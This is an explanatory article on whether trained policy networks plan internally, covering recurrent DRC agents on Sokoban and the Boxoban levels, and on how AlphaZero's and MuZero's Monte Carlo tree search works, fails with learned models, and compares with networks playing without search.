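# Planning learned inside a trained policy network compared with explicit search at decision time

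## Policies, planning and search: the background

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing what to do next by considering what each option would lead to, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of continuations before moving. DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero plan with a search program, which builds a tree of possible futures before each move and picks the move that comes out best. Other systems have no search program and simply play the move that a trained neural network outputs for the current position. Some of these networks still behave as if they plan, and researchers have found representations of moves the system has not yet made inside a few of them. Whether a trained network can find a route that never appeared in training without a search program is partly a question for experiments. The answer also depends on what planning means, which researchers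 disagree about.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, the program that makes the decisions, by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, then repeats these steps until the episode ends. In a puzzle game, the agent observes the board and its actions are moves. The designers reward it for finishing the puzzle, without telling it which moves were good.

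The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In the systems at issue here a neural network supplies it: a policy network maps what the agent observes to probabilities over its next actions. Usually the same network also puts out a value, a prediction of the total future reward from the given situation. If R_t is the reward at step t, the total from that step onwards is

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

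where γ, a number no greater than 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value is the average G_t that the agent can expect. Reward and value can come apart, and in puzzles they often do. A move may pay at once and lead into a dead end.

A world model predicts the result of an action. Given a board and the action "left", it returns the next board. Programmers can write one by hand, as they did with the rules of chess for AlphaZero, or the agent can learn one from experience, as MuZero does.

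Model-free reinforcement learning leaves this component out and adjusts the policy network from reward alone. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained their agents in this way, changing the network's weights in proportion to

(g_t − v(h_t)) ∇ log π(a_t | h_t).

h_t is the history of observations, v(h_t) is the value the network predicted, g_t is an estimate of the return that followed, and π(a_t | h_t) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. If the estimated return is higher than the predicted value, the bracket is positive and the action becomes more likely in similar situations, and if it is lower, the action becomes less likely. The formula has no term for how the action changes the board.

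"Model-free" therefore describes how a network is designed and trained, and the trained weights may still contain a model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network trained this way and found parts of a transition model in it, meaning weights that encode how a move changes a position.

### Where the computation happens

People run together three things under the name of planning, and much confusion comes from that.

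A system can plan only during training, an approach usually called background planning. A world model generates imagined experience, and the agent updates its policy on that experience much as if it were real. The agent does not use the model when it acts. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) gives as the classic example Dyna, an early design that simulates data with a model and then trains on it with ordinary model-free methods. Background planning is attractive because imagined experience takes fewer resources to produce than real experience, but the finished policy is as brittle as any other when the agent meets something unlike its training.

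Decision-time search is a program outside the network that generates and compares possible futures before each action. It starts from the agent's current situation and uses all its computation for that one decision. It needs new computation for every action, but an operator who wants better actions can give it more time.

A policy network passes an observation through its layers and outputs action probabilities. The number of layers limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before the agent must act. A recurrent network loosens this limit because it keeps an internal state between steps and can continue unfinished work. Guez and colleagues introduced one such network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its best-known version, DRC(3,3), runs three layers three times per step, for nine sequential layers of computation before each action. The DRC has no hand-coded search routine,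 so any planning it does was learned in training.

MuZero uses search to compute targets for its network to imitate, to choose the moves that generate training data, and to choose moves in actual play. Hamrick and colleagues show that an experimenter can switch these uses on and off separately. A network trained with search but played without it is an amortised policy, meaning that it has absorbed in training the results of computation it would otherwise do before each action. Win rates alone will not distinguish between two explanations for such a network's strong moves: it may map familiar-looking positions to the moves that search used to recommend in positions of that type, or its layers may work through future moves each time it chooses one.

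### Sokoban

Much of the research on planning inside networks uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player, a warehouse keeper, pushes boxes onto target squares. The board is a grid of walls and open floor with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction if that square holds neither a wall nor another box; otherwise nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. Any box may go on any target, and the level ends when every target has a box.

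The ban on pulling makes mistakes permanent. If a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left, the player cannot push it down or right, because that would require standing inside a wall. The box will stay there for good, and since there are no spare boxes, the level is lost unless that corner is a target. A box against the outer wall can move along the wall but never away from it.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built levels with a subtler trap. One box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and a second target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable, even though it looks like progress. The player must first push that box out of the way.

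The reward encourages an agent that considers only the next step to fall into this trap. Guez and colleagues, and later Bush and colleagues, used a scheme that gives 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and deducts 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. An agent that solves a four-box level in 40 steps without pushing a box off a target collects 4 + 10 − 0.4 = 13.6 points, before any discounting. The greedy push at the corridor earns 1 point immediately but forfeits the 10 for finishing. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, deducted 0.1 per step instead, so the same solution would earn 10 points.

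*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (Culberson, 1997) proved that deciding whether a Sokoban level has a solution is a PSPACE-complete problem. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially (as some fixed power) with the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is as hard as any other problem in it, because all the others can be translated into it efficiently. Culberson's construction turns a Turing machine with a finite tape, a standard mathematical model of a computer with limited memory, into a Sokoban level that is solvable exactly when the machine halts and accepts its input. The player's moves trace the machine's run, which can be very long even on a short tape, so a level of modest size can have an enormously long solution. No method can solve all Sokoban levels in polynomial time unless every problem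 in PSPACE can also be solved in polynomial time.

This theorem concerns levels of unlimited size, so it does not show that a network must search to play the small levels that researchers use. On an 8 by 8 floor with no inner walls, four identical boxes and a player can stand in about 38 million different arrangements (635,376 ways to place the boxes, times 60 squares for the player), and a computer can go through all of them. Simple memorisation still fails on these small levels because the walls, boxes and targets change every time.

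### The Boxoban levels

The standard supply of such levels is Boxoban, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, released from DeepMind. Each level is a 10 by 10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The edge squares are always wall, which leaves 8 by 8 squares for play. The levels come in sets of rising difficulty:

| Set | Levels | How the makers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation, 1,000 for testing | Straight from a random level generator |
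| Medium | 450,000 for training, 50,000 for validation | Fresh levels that a small DRC failed in ten attempts |
| Hard | 3,332 | Medium-type levels that a larger DRC failed in ten attempts |

The medium and hard sets consist of levels that trained networks failed to solve. For the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1), the smallest version, and reset its internal state at every time step. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it could not solve. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved around 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 it failed to solve.

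A hard level is thus one that a particular kind of network failed to solve. It need not have a long solution or be hard for a search program. Comparing a DRC with tree search on the hard set puts the DRC at a disadvantage, because the levels were selected for being unsolved by its close relatives. The medium set should contain many levels where carrying work over from one step to the next helps, because the network used to filter it could not do this. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the easier sets contain the occasional difficult level. This follows from filtering only the harder sets.

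### What counts as planning

In the textbook view, an agent plans if it uses a world model to consider possible future situations and chooses its actions accordingly. Guez and colleagues sum up this tradition as requiring "explicit deliberation using a model". AlphaZero and MuZero meet this definition, but a DRC does not. On a strict reading, no experiment on a DRC's behaviour could change that, because the definition depends on the agent's design.

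Guez and colleagues object to defining planning by the machinery that carries it out. Such a definition would exclude a deep network trained to imitate a planning program almost perfectly, just because its machinery is different. They propose to judge by behaviour instead, and they look for three properties. A planning agent should generalise to new arrangements, since it can compute an answer for a position it has never seen. It should learn from relatively little data, on the reasoning that the rules of chess are easier to learn than the value of every chess position. It should also do better with extra time, which they test by forcing the agent to stay put at the start of a level while its network keeps running.

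This approach applies to any system, including one whose internals nobody understands. Its weakness is that other mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, the convolutions in a DRC combine information from neighbouring squares, so the extra time from a few idle steps might help only because information has had longer to cross the board. Bush and colleagues raise the more general worry that a complicated set of learned rules of thumb could be mistaken for planning in the environments researchers happen to test.

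Bush and colleagues therefore look inside the network. On their account, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They drop the requirement for a separate world model, so the agent can predict consequences by any means. Researchers can test the first and third conditions directly. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a chosen fact from the network's internal activations, to see whether the activations encode future moves. They can then alter the activations to see whether behaviour changes to match. Evaluation is harder to test because researchers have to infer it from how a plan changes.

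Taufeeque and colleagues fairly object that "a DRC plans" had never had a precise meaning, and they separate representing a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict the agent's later actions from the network's present state, given a hypothetical later position (for example, which way a box will go if it reaches a certain square), and if changing the network's state changes those actions accordingly. Search also requires generating more than one possible plan, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value, though the plans may be fragments and the evaluation may be rough.

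A hypothetical agent in the corridor level shows how far these definitions diverge. It is a single network trained on reward alone. At first its internal state marks the obvious route, which pushes the near box onto the near target. Over the next few passes through the layers, an inhibiting signal spreads back from the blocked corridor, the marks fade, and marks for a different route replace them. The agent follows this second route, moving the near box aside, going down the corridor, and pushing the far box onto its target before doing the same with the near box. If a researcher overwrites the marks, the agent follows the new ones. It learned from a fairly small number of levels, but it also copes with unfamiliar ones and improves when given extra time.

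This agent does not plan by the textbook definition, because it has no world model and no procedure that uses one. One could argue that the spreading signal is a kind of model, but then the dispute is about what counts as a model. The agent does plan by the behavioural criteria of Guez and colleagues, and also by the standard of Bush and colleagues if the fading of the bad route counts as an evaluation. By the standard of Taufeeque and colleagues, it has a plan that causally affects its actions, but it probably does not search, because the routes came one after the other and nothing ranked them. One could argue, however, that giving up a route when it fails is already a comparison, with the alternatives arriving late. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues differ on whether there is search, although they studied very similar networks. The former describe the process as resembling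 search, while the latter conclude, with low confidence, that explicit search is absent.

A slightly different agent might mark one good route immediately, because the level resembles earlier ones, and never revise it. Nothing evaluates the route, so this agent does not plan in Bush and colleagues' sense, but it still has a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense. It also has look-ahead if the later part of the route helps to determine the first move. Look-ahead means using represented future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the agent compares alternatives. Extra time would not help the agent, so it fails one of the behavioural tests, though on most levels an observer who saw only its moves could not tell it from the first agent.

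The behavioural criteria can also err in the other direction. An agent might use tree search with a badly learned world model that sometimes predicts that boxes slide through walls. It explicitly compares many possible futures and selects the best, so it counts as searching by the textbook definition. On new levels, it may still perform worse than the agent that never revises anything.

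## How AlphaZero and MuZero search before each move

The harm a faulty world model does depends on how the search uses the model's predictions. AlphaZero and MuZero both use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), but AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game and MuZero with a learned model.

### One simulation

The root of the search tree is the current position, and each branch is a move that leads to another position. The program extends the tree by running simulations, each of which normally adds one position. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move of its training games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). A chess player often has about 30 legal moves, so looking once at every move and every reply would take about 900 positions. That is more than 800 simulations can cover, so the search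 has to select which moves to explore.

For every move a in a position s, the program keeps three numbers. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. Q(s,a) is the average of the evaluations those simulations returned, and is 0 before the first one. P(s,a), the prior, is the probability the policy network gave the move when the program first reached the position.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, divides a simulation into four phases. In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until a move leads out of the tree. In the expansion phase, it adds the new position to the tree; AlphaZero works out this position from the rules. In the evaluation phase, the network runs once on the new position and outputs priors for its moves and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).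 If the game is over, AlphaZero uses the real result instead of the network's value. In the backup phase, the program goes back along the path to the root, adding one to each move's N and including the new value in its average Q. The value changes sign between one player's moves and the other's because a good position for one is bad for the other.

The score used in selection decides where the 800 simulations go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that AlphaZero generalises. The program takes the move

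argmax over a of [ Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)) ]

where the sum runs over all moves b from the position. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the search has not examined much. The bonus is proportional to the prior, so the moves that the policy network prefers get their visits first. Each visit to a move increases 1 + N(s,a) and reduces that move's bonus. The square root grows with every visit to the position, so the bonus of a neglected move slowly rises. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts against the average. MuZero replaces c with a quantity that starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly, to about 1.29 after 800 visits.

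When the simulations are done, the program plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, because a high average may rest on one or two evaluations that happened to be too high. A move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search examines more of the positions that follow it.

### How search overturns the network's first choice

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, so without search the program would most likely play A. Suppose also that every simulation through A returns a value of −0.5 and every simulation through B returns +0.4. (In a real search these values vary because each simulation reaches a new position.) In this example, c is 1 and ties go to the move with the higher prior.

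| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken | Visits afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0.20 | B | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.54 | B | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.52 | B | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B | 1, 4 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.49 | B | 1, 5 |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.482 | B | 1, 6 |

The first simulation goes to A on the tie-break and returns a bad evaluation, which lowers A's average to −0.5. In the second, A scores −0.5 + 0.8 × 1/2 = −0.1 and B scores 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2, so the search tries B. B evaluates well and keeps the lead through the seventh simulation, when A's growing bonus has narrowed the gap to 0.002. After seven simulations A has one visit and B has six, so the program plays B. An eighth simulation would return to A. Visits to A become rarer as the search continues, and after 800 simulations A would have 24 visits and B 776.

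The information that changed the decision came from the same network. Its policy output at the root gave A a higher probability than B, but its values for the positions after the two moves favoured B. The search used those values to revise the initial preference for A.

A low prior can also keep the search from trying a good move. Suppose move A has a prior of 0.99 and a constant evaluation of +0.3, while move B has a prior of 0.01 and wins the game outright. Until the search visits B, B's score after n simulations is 0.01 × √n, which does not overtake A's score until n reaches 1,089, so a search of 800 simulations would never try the winning move. AlphaZero reduces this danger in training by adding random noise to the priors at the root.

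Averaging over many positions gives the search some protection against bad evaluations because, Silver and colleagues argue, the network's errors can cancel out. Stockfish, the leading chess program AlphaZero played against, used alpha-beta search, which values a position by the best line each side can force. One badly misjudged position at the end of such a line can decide the value at the root. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games. However, errors cancel only when some are too high and others too low, so averaging does not correct the network when it misjudges a whole family of positions in the same direction.

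### MuZero's learned model

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, kept this search almost unchanged and replaced the rules with three functions that MuZero learns:

- The encoding function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k).
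- The prediction function f turns a hidden state into a policy and a value: p^k, v^k = f(s^k).

To consider moving right and then up in Sokoban, MuZero would encode the board once, apply g with "right", apply g to the result with "up", and then apply f to get the value of the resulting position. It never produces a picture of the board. Backup counts the predicted rewards along the way as well as the value at the end, so the estimate for this two-step path is r¹ + γr² + γ²v². Each simulation calls g and f once, for the position it adds.

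Training determines what these hidden states contain. The training program takes a stretch of real play, encodes its first observation, and applies g for five steps using the actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the result of the search at that point. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the differences. The program never compares a hidden state with the next board or screen, so the model can ignore details that don't affect reward, value or policy. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gives the right returns for plans, regardless of what its internal states contain.

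The drawback is that two very different models can make the same predictions about all the play the agent has produced, and training does not favor the one that is also right elsewhere. If the agent has stopped pushing boxes along a certain kind of wall, its recent games contain little evidence of what would happen if it did.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to determine the next position, the legal moves and whether the game has ended. MuZero checks move legality only at the root of its search tree. Deeper in the tree, it can consider illegal moves or continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues accept this because the network quickly learns to give very low probabilities to moves that never occur in the games it trains on.

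MuZero, which searches with a learned model, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, it also continued to improve when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training, and it performed about as well as a search that used the exact rules. On the 57 Atari benchmark games, more search raised the score only up to about 100 simulations, after which the score stayed level or fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the model was less accurate for Atari games.

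### Where the model is wrong

A search has no independent check on the predictions it uses. In the example with A and B, the arithmetic would be the same if B's +0.4 depended on a prediction that a box would pass through a wall. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) explains that as the number of simulations increases, the values in the tree approach those of the best policy inside the learned model, and that this policy may be arbitrarily bad in the real environment where the model is inaccurate. The paper therefore proposes estimating the model's uncertainty and carrying it through the tree along with the values.

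Errors lead the search to a worse move only if they differ between moves. If μ is a move's true value and Δ is the error in the search's average for that move, the search prefers B to a better move A when Δ_B − Δ_A is greater than μ_A − μ_B. Overrating every move by the same amount therefore doesn't change the choice, but a model that is accurate on familiar moves and erratic on unfamiliar ones can change it.

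He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found the second pattern. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft gently) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They measured error as the gap between the discounted rewards that a sequence of actions earns and the rewards that the model predicts for it. Even for the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero only for short sequences and grew with their length. They then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, or four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error grew as the sequences became less likely.

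In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also made large errors when used to evaluate the policies that the same agents had later in training. An early model therefore often failed to assign a higher value to a better policy, and in those cases a longer search inside the model would not find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps.

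In their last experiment, He and colleagues measured how this affects planning. They removed the value network from the search, so that only the model could supply information about the future, and estimated values by playing random moves inside the model. They ran the search with the trained prior and with a uniform prior that treated all actions alike, and repeated both with the true environment in place of the learned model.

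| | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, trained prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Some success, far below the true environment | Better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar Lander | Complete failure | Better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | Complete failure | No better than the policy network alone |

Where search with the learned model did beat the policy network, the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true environment. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues found that the model's errors were smaller on search paths chosen by the trained prior than on those chosen by the uniform prior. Besides saving time, the trained prior keeps the search close to what the agent usually does, where the model is more accurate.

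These are small tasks, and removing the value network makes the test harsher than real play. When the same agents sampled their actions in both cases, they did substantially better with the full search than with their policy networks alone. The experiment isolates the model's contribution and provides strong evidence about it.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) asked how MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate model. They trained agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, and added a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded boards stayed clear for a few steps of look-ahead but had blurred by step 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects became blurry or wrong, and in Breakout the decoder could not show the ball even before the model had taken a step. Errors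 were generally larger for positions from the beginning of training, which no longer came up in the latest network's own games.

The search trees in Gomoku contained impossible futures, such as a stone placed on an occupied point or play continuing after someone had won. The boards decoded from these futures were blurry, but the values often remained accurate. When Guei and colleagues ran the model past the end of finished games, its values still matched the result for about ten more steps.

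Averaging partly explains MuZero's resilience. Guei and colleagues compared the error of a single value with the error of a mean over 15 or 30 successive steps. Search trees have an average depth of about 15 with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000. In Go, the means had much smaller errors because the individual values fluctuated above and below the correct ones. The results in Gomoku were similar. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the model's values erred in a consistent direction, but the error stayed bounded.

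They then varied the number of simulations per move. Go and Gomoku agents improved with more simulations, while Pong agents, which already scored close to the maximum, stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. These networks were much smaller than DeepMind's and trained with only 16 or 18 simulations per move, so the number at which more search becomes harmful may differ for the original MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues saw a smaller drop in larger agents, whose median score across tasks was 4.7 percentage points lower with 625 simulations than with the usual number.

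The two studies' findings are consistent. Guei and colleagues kept the prior and the value network, and their agents tolerated considerable error in the model. When He and colleagues removed both, the model alone was not enough for effective search.

### Where exact rules do not help

Exact rules remove errors in the predicted positions but not in the value estimates. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which examines every action without regard to the prior, performance collapsed even though the search had the true simulator. In Sokoban the agent has five actions (the four moves and staying put), so five steps of this search evaluate the result of each, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network is least reliable after actions that the policy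 rarely takes, and an agent that compares all actions by value is likely to pick one that the network overrates.

A much larger search guided by the prior can fail in the same way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program that searches with the exact rules, as AlphaZero does. The opponent steers the game toward a circular group of stones that KataGo misjudges. It won 72% of its games even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which makes KataGo far stronger than any human player. KataGo's developer added such positions to the training, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a new version of the attack that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. More search lowered the attackers' win rates, but KataGo misjudged so many positions in the tree that averaging could not remove the error.

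### Finding an unfamiliar route

A search that uses the exact rules predicts the board correctly at every depth, even along unusual sequences of actions. If a simulation reaches the solved level, the true reward enters the averages in place of the network's estimate for that position, so deeper search depends less on the network's estimates. A learned model's errors grow with depth and with the rarity of the actions, so its predictions are least reliable along long, unfamiliar sequences.

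The model may predict success for a route that does not work. MuZero can often recover from this because it searches again from the real board after every action, but in Sokoban it cannot recover if the first push has already jammed a box in a corner. The model may also predict failure for a route that does work. The agent then never tries the route, so it never gets the observation that would correct the mistake.

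Relying on the trained prior steers the search away from many bad moves, but it can also miss good ones, such as the move with a prior of 0.01 in the example. Giving the prior less weight lets the search reach situations where the model is least accurate. Recent work on robots and simulated control shows how the model's errors can then mislead a planner. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. The planner solved some problems after a few rounds but failed them after more, because the later plans improved only the model's ratings. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) reports that a larger search helps while the model's errors are small, but that once they grow, the planner picks the actions that the model overrates most. *Back on Track* (2026) responds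 much as MuZero does, by sampling a robot's candidate actions near those of its trained policy, which reduces the problem without removing it. These planners do not use MCTS, but they also choose among predicted futures.

The more direct remedy is to try the unfamiliar action, record what happens and retrain the model on the result, which is one of the options in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026). This does not help an agent that must find an unfamiliar route on its first attempt.

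AlphaZero's exact rules give it an advantage on such a route, but it still depends on its network. A 40-step Sokoban solution is one of 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, sequences of moves. A search of 800 simulations can reach the end of it only if the network's priors and values already favor most of the right moves. Hamrick and colleagues found that even a perfect simulator helped MuZero only to a limited extent on mazes unlike those in training.

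## What remains when search is switched off

AlphaZero and MuZero train a network to reproduce the results of its searches, and the network's priors then guide later searches. Researchers can switch the search off and let the network choose moves by itself. The drop in strength shows how much the search still adds to what the network has learned.

### Training a network on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero, whose training method AlphaZero inherited, alternates between playing and imitating. While playing, it runs a search in every position and converts the visit counts at the root into probabilities:

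π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. When τ is 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits. In the earlier example, seven simulations gave move A one visit and move B six, so the search probabilities are 1/7 and 6/7. With τ at 1/2, the same visits would give 1/37 and 36/37. The program draws its move from these probabilities and plays the game to the end. For every position it stores the board, the search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 otherwise.

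The training program then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, which Silver and colleagues define as

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the network's value v towards the real result. The last term discourages large weights (this c has nothing to do with the constant in the search formula). The middle term is the cross-entropy, which compares the network's move probabilities p with the search probabilities π. For the target of 1/7 and 6/7, it takes these values:

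| Network's probability for A | Network's probability for B | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1/7 | 6/7 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The loss in the first row, before training, is −(1/7) ln 0.8 − (6/7) ln 0.2 = 0.03 + 1.38 = 1.41. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the search's, and it rises again if the network's probability for B goes above the search's 6/7. The network computes its probabilities from a raw score for each move, and the slope of the loss with respect to a move's score is p(a) − π(a). This slope is +0.66 for A and −0.66 for B, so a training step lowers A's score and raises B's.

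The next search starts from the new probabilities. If the network had learned the target exactly and the evaluations stayed the same, all seven simulations of a second search would go to B. In a real game, they would examine the positions that follow B, which the first search had less time to examine. The second search then produces a new target, and the cycle repeats. The network learns from the search as an apprentice learns from an expert. Hamrick and colleagues trace the cycle's usual name, expert iteration, to work by Anthony, Tian and Barber in 2017.

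The cycle works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does alone. When the search is wrong, the network learns the error, and the game result z is the only training signal that comes from outside the search. The search is also hard to match, because AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training and the network has to predict their outcome in one pass, using the same weights for every position.

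### Go and chess networks playing alone

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with and without search after 40 days of training and 29 million games. They used Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead predicts winning about 75% of games. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Its raw network, which played the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055. The 2,130-point gap implies that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, though ratings this far apart are estimated from results against players in between.

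The raw network was still a strong player. It had been trained on good searches and chose each move in a single pass, yet it rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Fan had weaker networks but searched extensively, using 176 graphics processors.

The two versions of AlphaGo Zero used very different amounts of computation per move. With a network half as deep, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so the version with search could probably run around 10,000 simulations in its five seconds per move.

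Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, and tested both programs on 10,000 puzzles.

| How the program chose moves | AlphaZero: Elo | AlphaZero: puzzles solved | Leela: Elo | Leela: puzzles solved |
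|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Search with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela, compared with their policy networks alone. These gaps are much smaller than in Go, but the searches were also much smaller.

The middle row is a borderline case of playing without search. The program tries every legal move, runs the value network on each resulting position and picks the move with the best result. This is a search one move deep using the exact rules. In both programs, this method beat the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues found the opposite when they made MuZero choose by value alone, so a value network's reliability on unlikely moves depends on the game and the training.

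*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measured a single network across a much wider range of search. The network was rated 1,658 when it played from its policy alone and 3,251 when it ran 100,000 searches per move, taking under five seconds per move on a consumer graphics card. The gains shrank as the search grew, and the last tenfold increase added 137 points.

The same project trained a much smaller network to imitate the full one. Even with ten times as many searches per move, the small network scored 241 points below the full network, reaching 2,873 with 100,000 searches against the full network's 10,000. But the small network needs less computation for each search, so the comparison exaggerates how far behind it would be with equal computation.

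### Which uses of search MuZero needs

These ratings compare a finished network with and without search, but the network was also trained with search. Hamrick and colleagues studied the uses of search in MuZero separately on eight tasks: Sokoban, 9×9 Go, the Atari games Hero and Ms. Pacman, Minipacman (a simplified Pacman), and three simulated control tasks. They scored each agent on a scale from 0%, a network with random weights, to 100%, full MuZero.

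| Variant | Policy targets in training | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step of look-ahead | Network | Network | 46.7% |
| Learn | Full search | Network | Network | 68.5% |
| Data | One step of look-ahead | Full search | Network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | Full search | Full search | Network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

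Using search either to compute the training targets or to gather data gave similar improvements, and using it for both nearly doubled the One-Step score. The agent that used it for both, Learn+Data, does not search during the test, so its 90.3% comes from the network alone. In a second experiment, Hamrick and colleagues tested fully trained agents with and without search on every task except Go, and search raised the score by 7.4 percentage points.

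The results behind the medians differed widely between tasks. Without search at test time, the Learn+Data agent kept 100.3% of full MuZero's score on Hero, 96.8% on Minipacman and 92.5% on Ms. Pacman. It kept only 55.5% on Go and 32.6% on Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed pendulum and balance it. In Go, it won 40% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, compared with 72% for full MuZero.

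Sokoban is in between, at 88.1%, but this figure understates the loss. Full MuZero solved 97% of levels and the network alone solved 85%, so switching off search made failures five times as common. Sokoban also depended more than any other task on training targets computed by search. The Data variant, which used search to choose its training moves but only one step of look-ahead for its targets, solved no levels when it played without search.

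When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search used in training to two steps ahead, the resulting networks still played reasonably well without search, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search during training helped in those two tasks but made the Minipacman network worse.

MuZero's searches in these experiments were small, from 10 simulations in Minipacman to 150 in Go, and relied on a learned model, both of which limit how much search could add. The model was probably not the main limit, though, because replacing it with the true simulator and running up to 625 simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points. The One-Step agent still learns a model that predicts one step ahead, so it is not a purely model-free baseline, and the 46.7% does not measure what an agent trained from reward alone would achieve.

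### A chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

A network can also learn from another program's search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network on evaluations that Stockfish 16 computed by searching. They took the positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 8,864 days to compute on a single processor.

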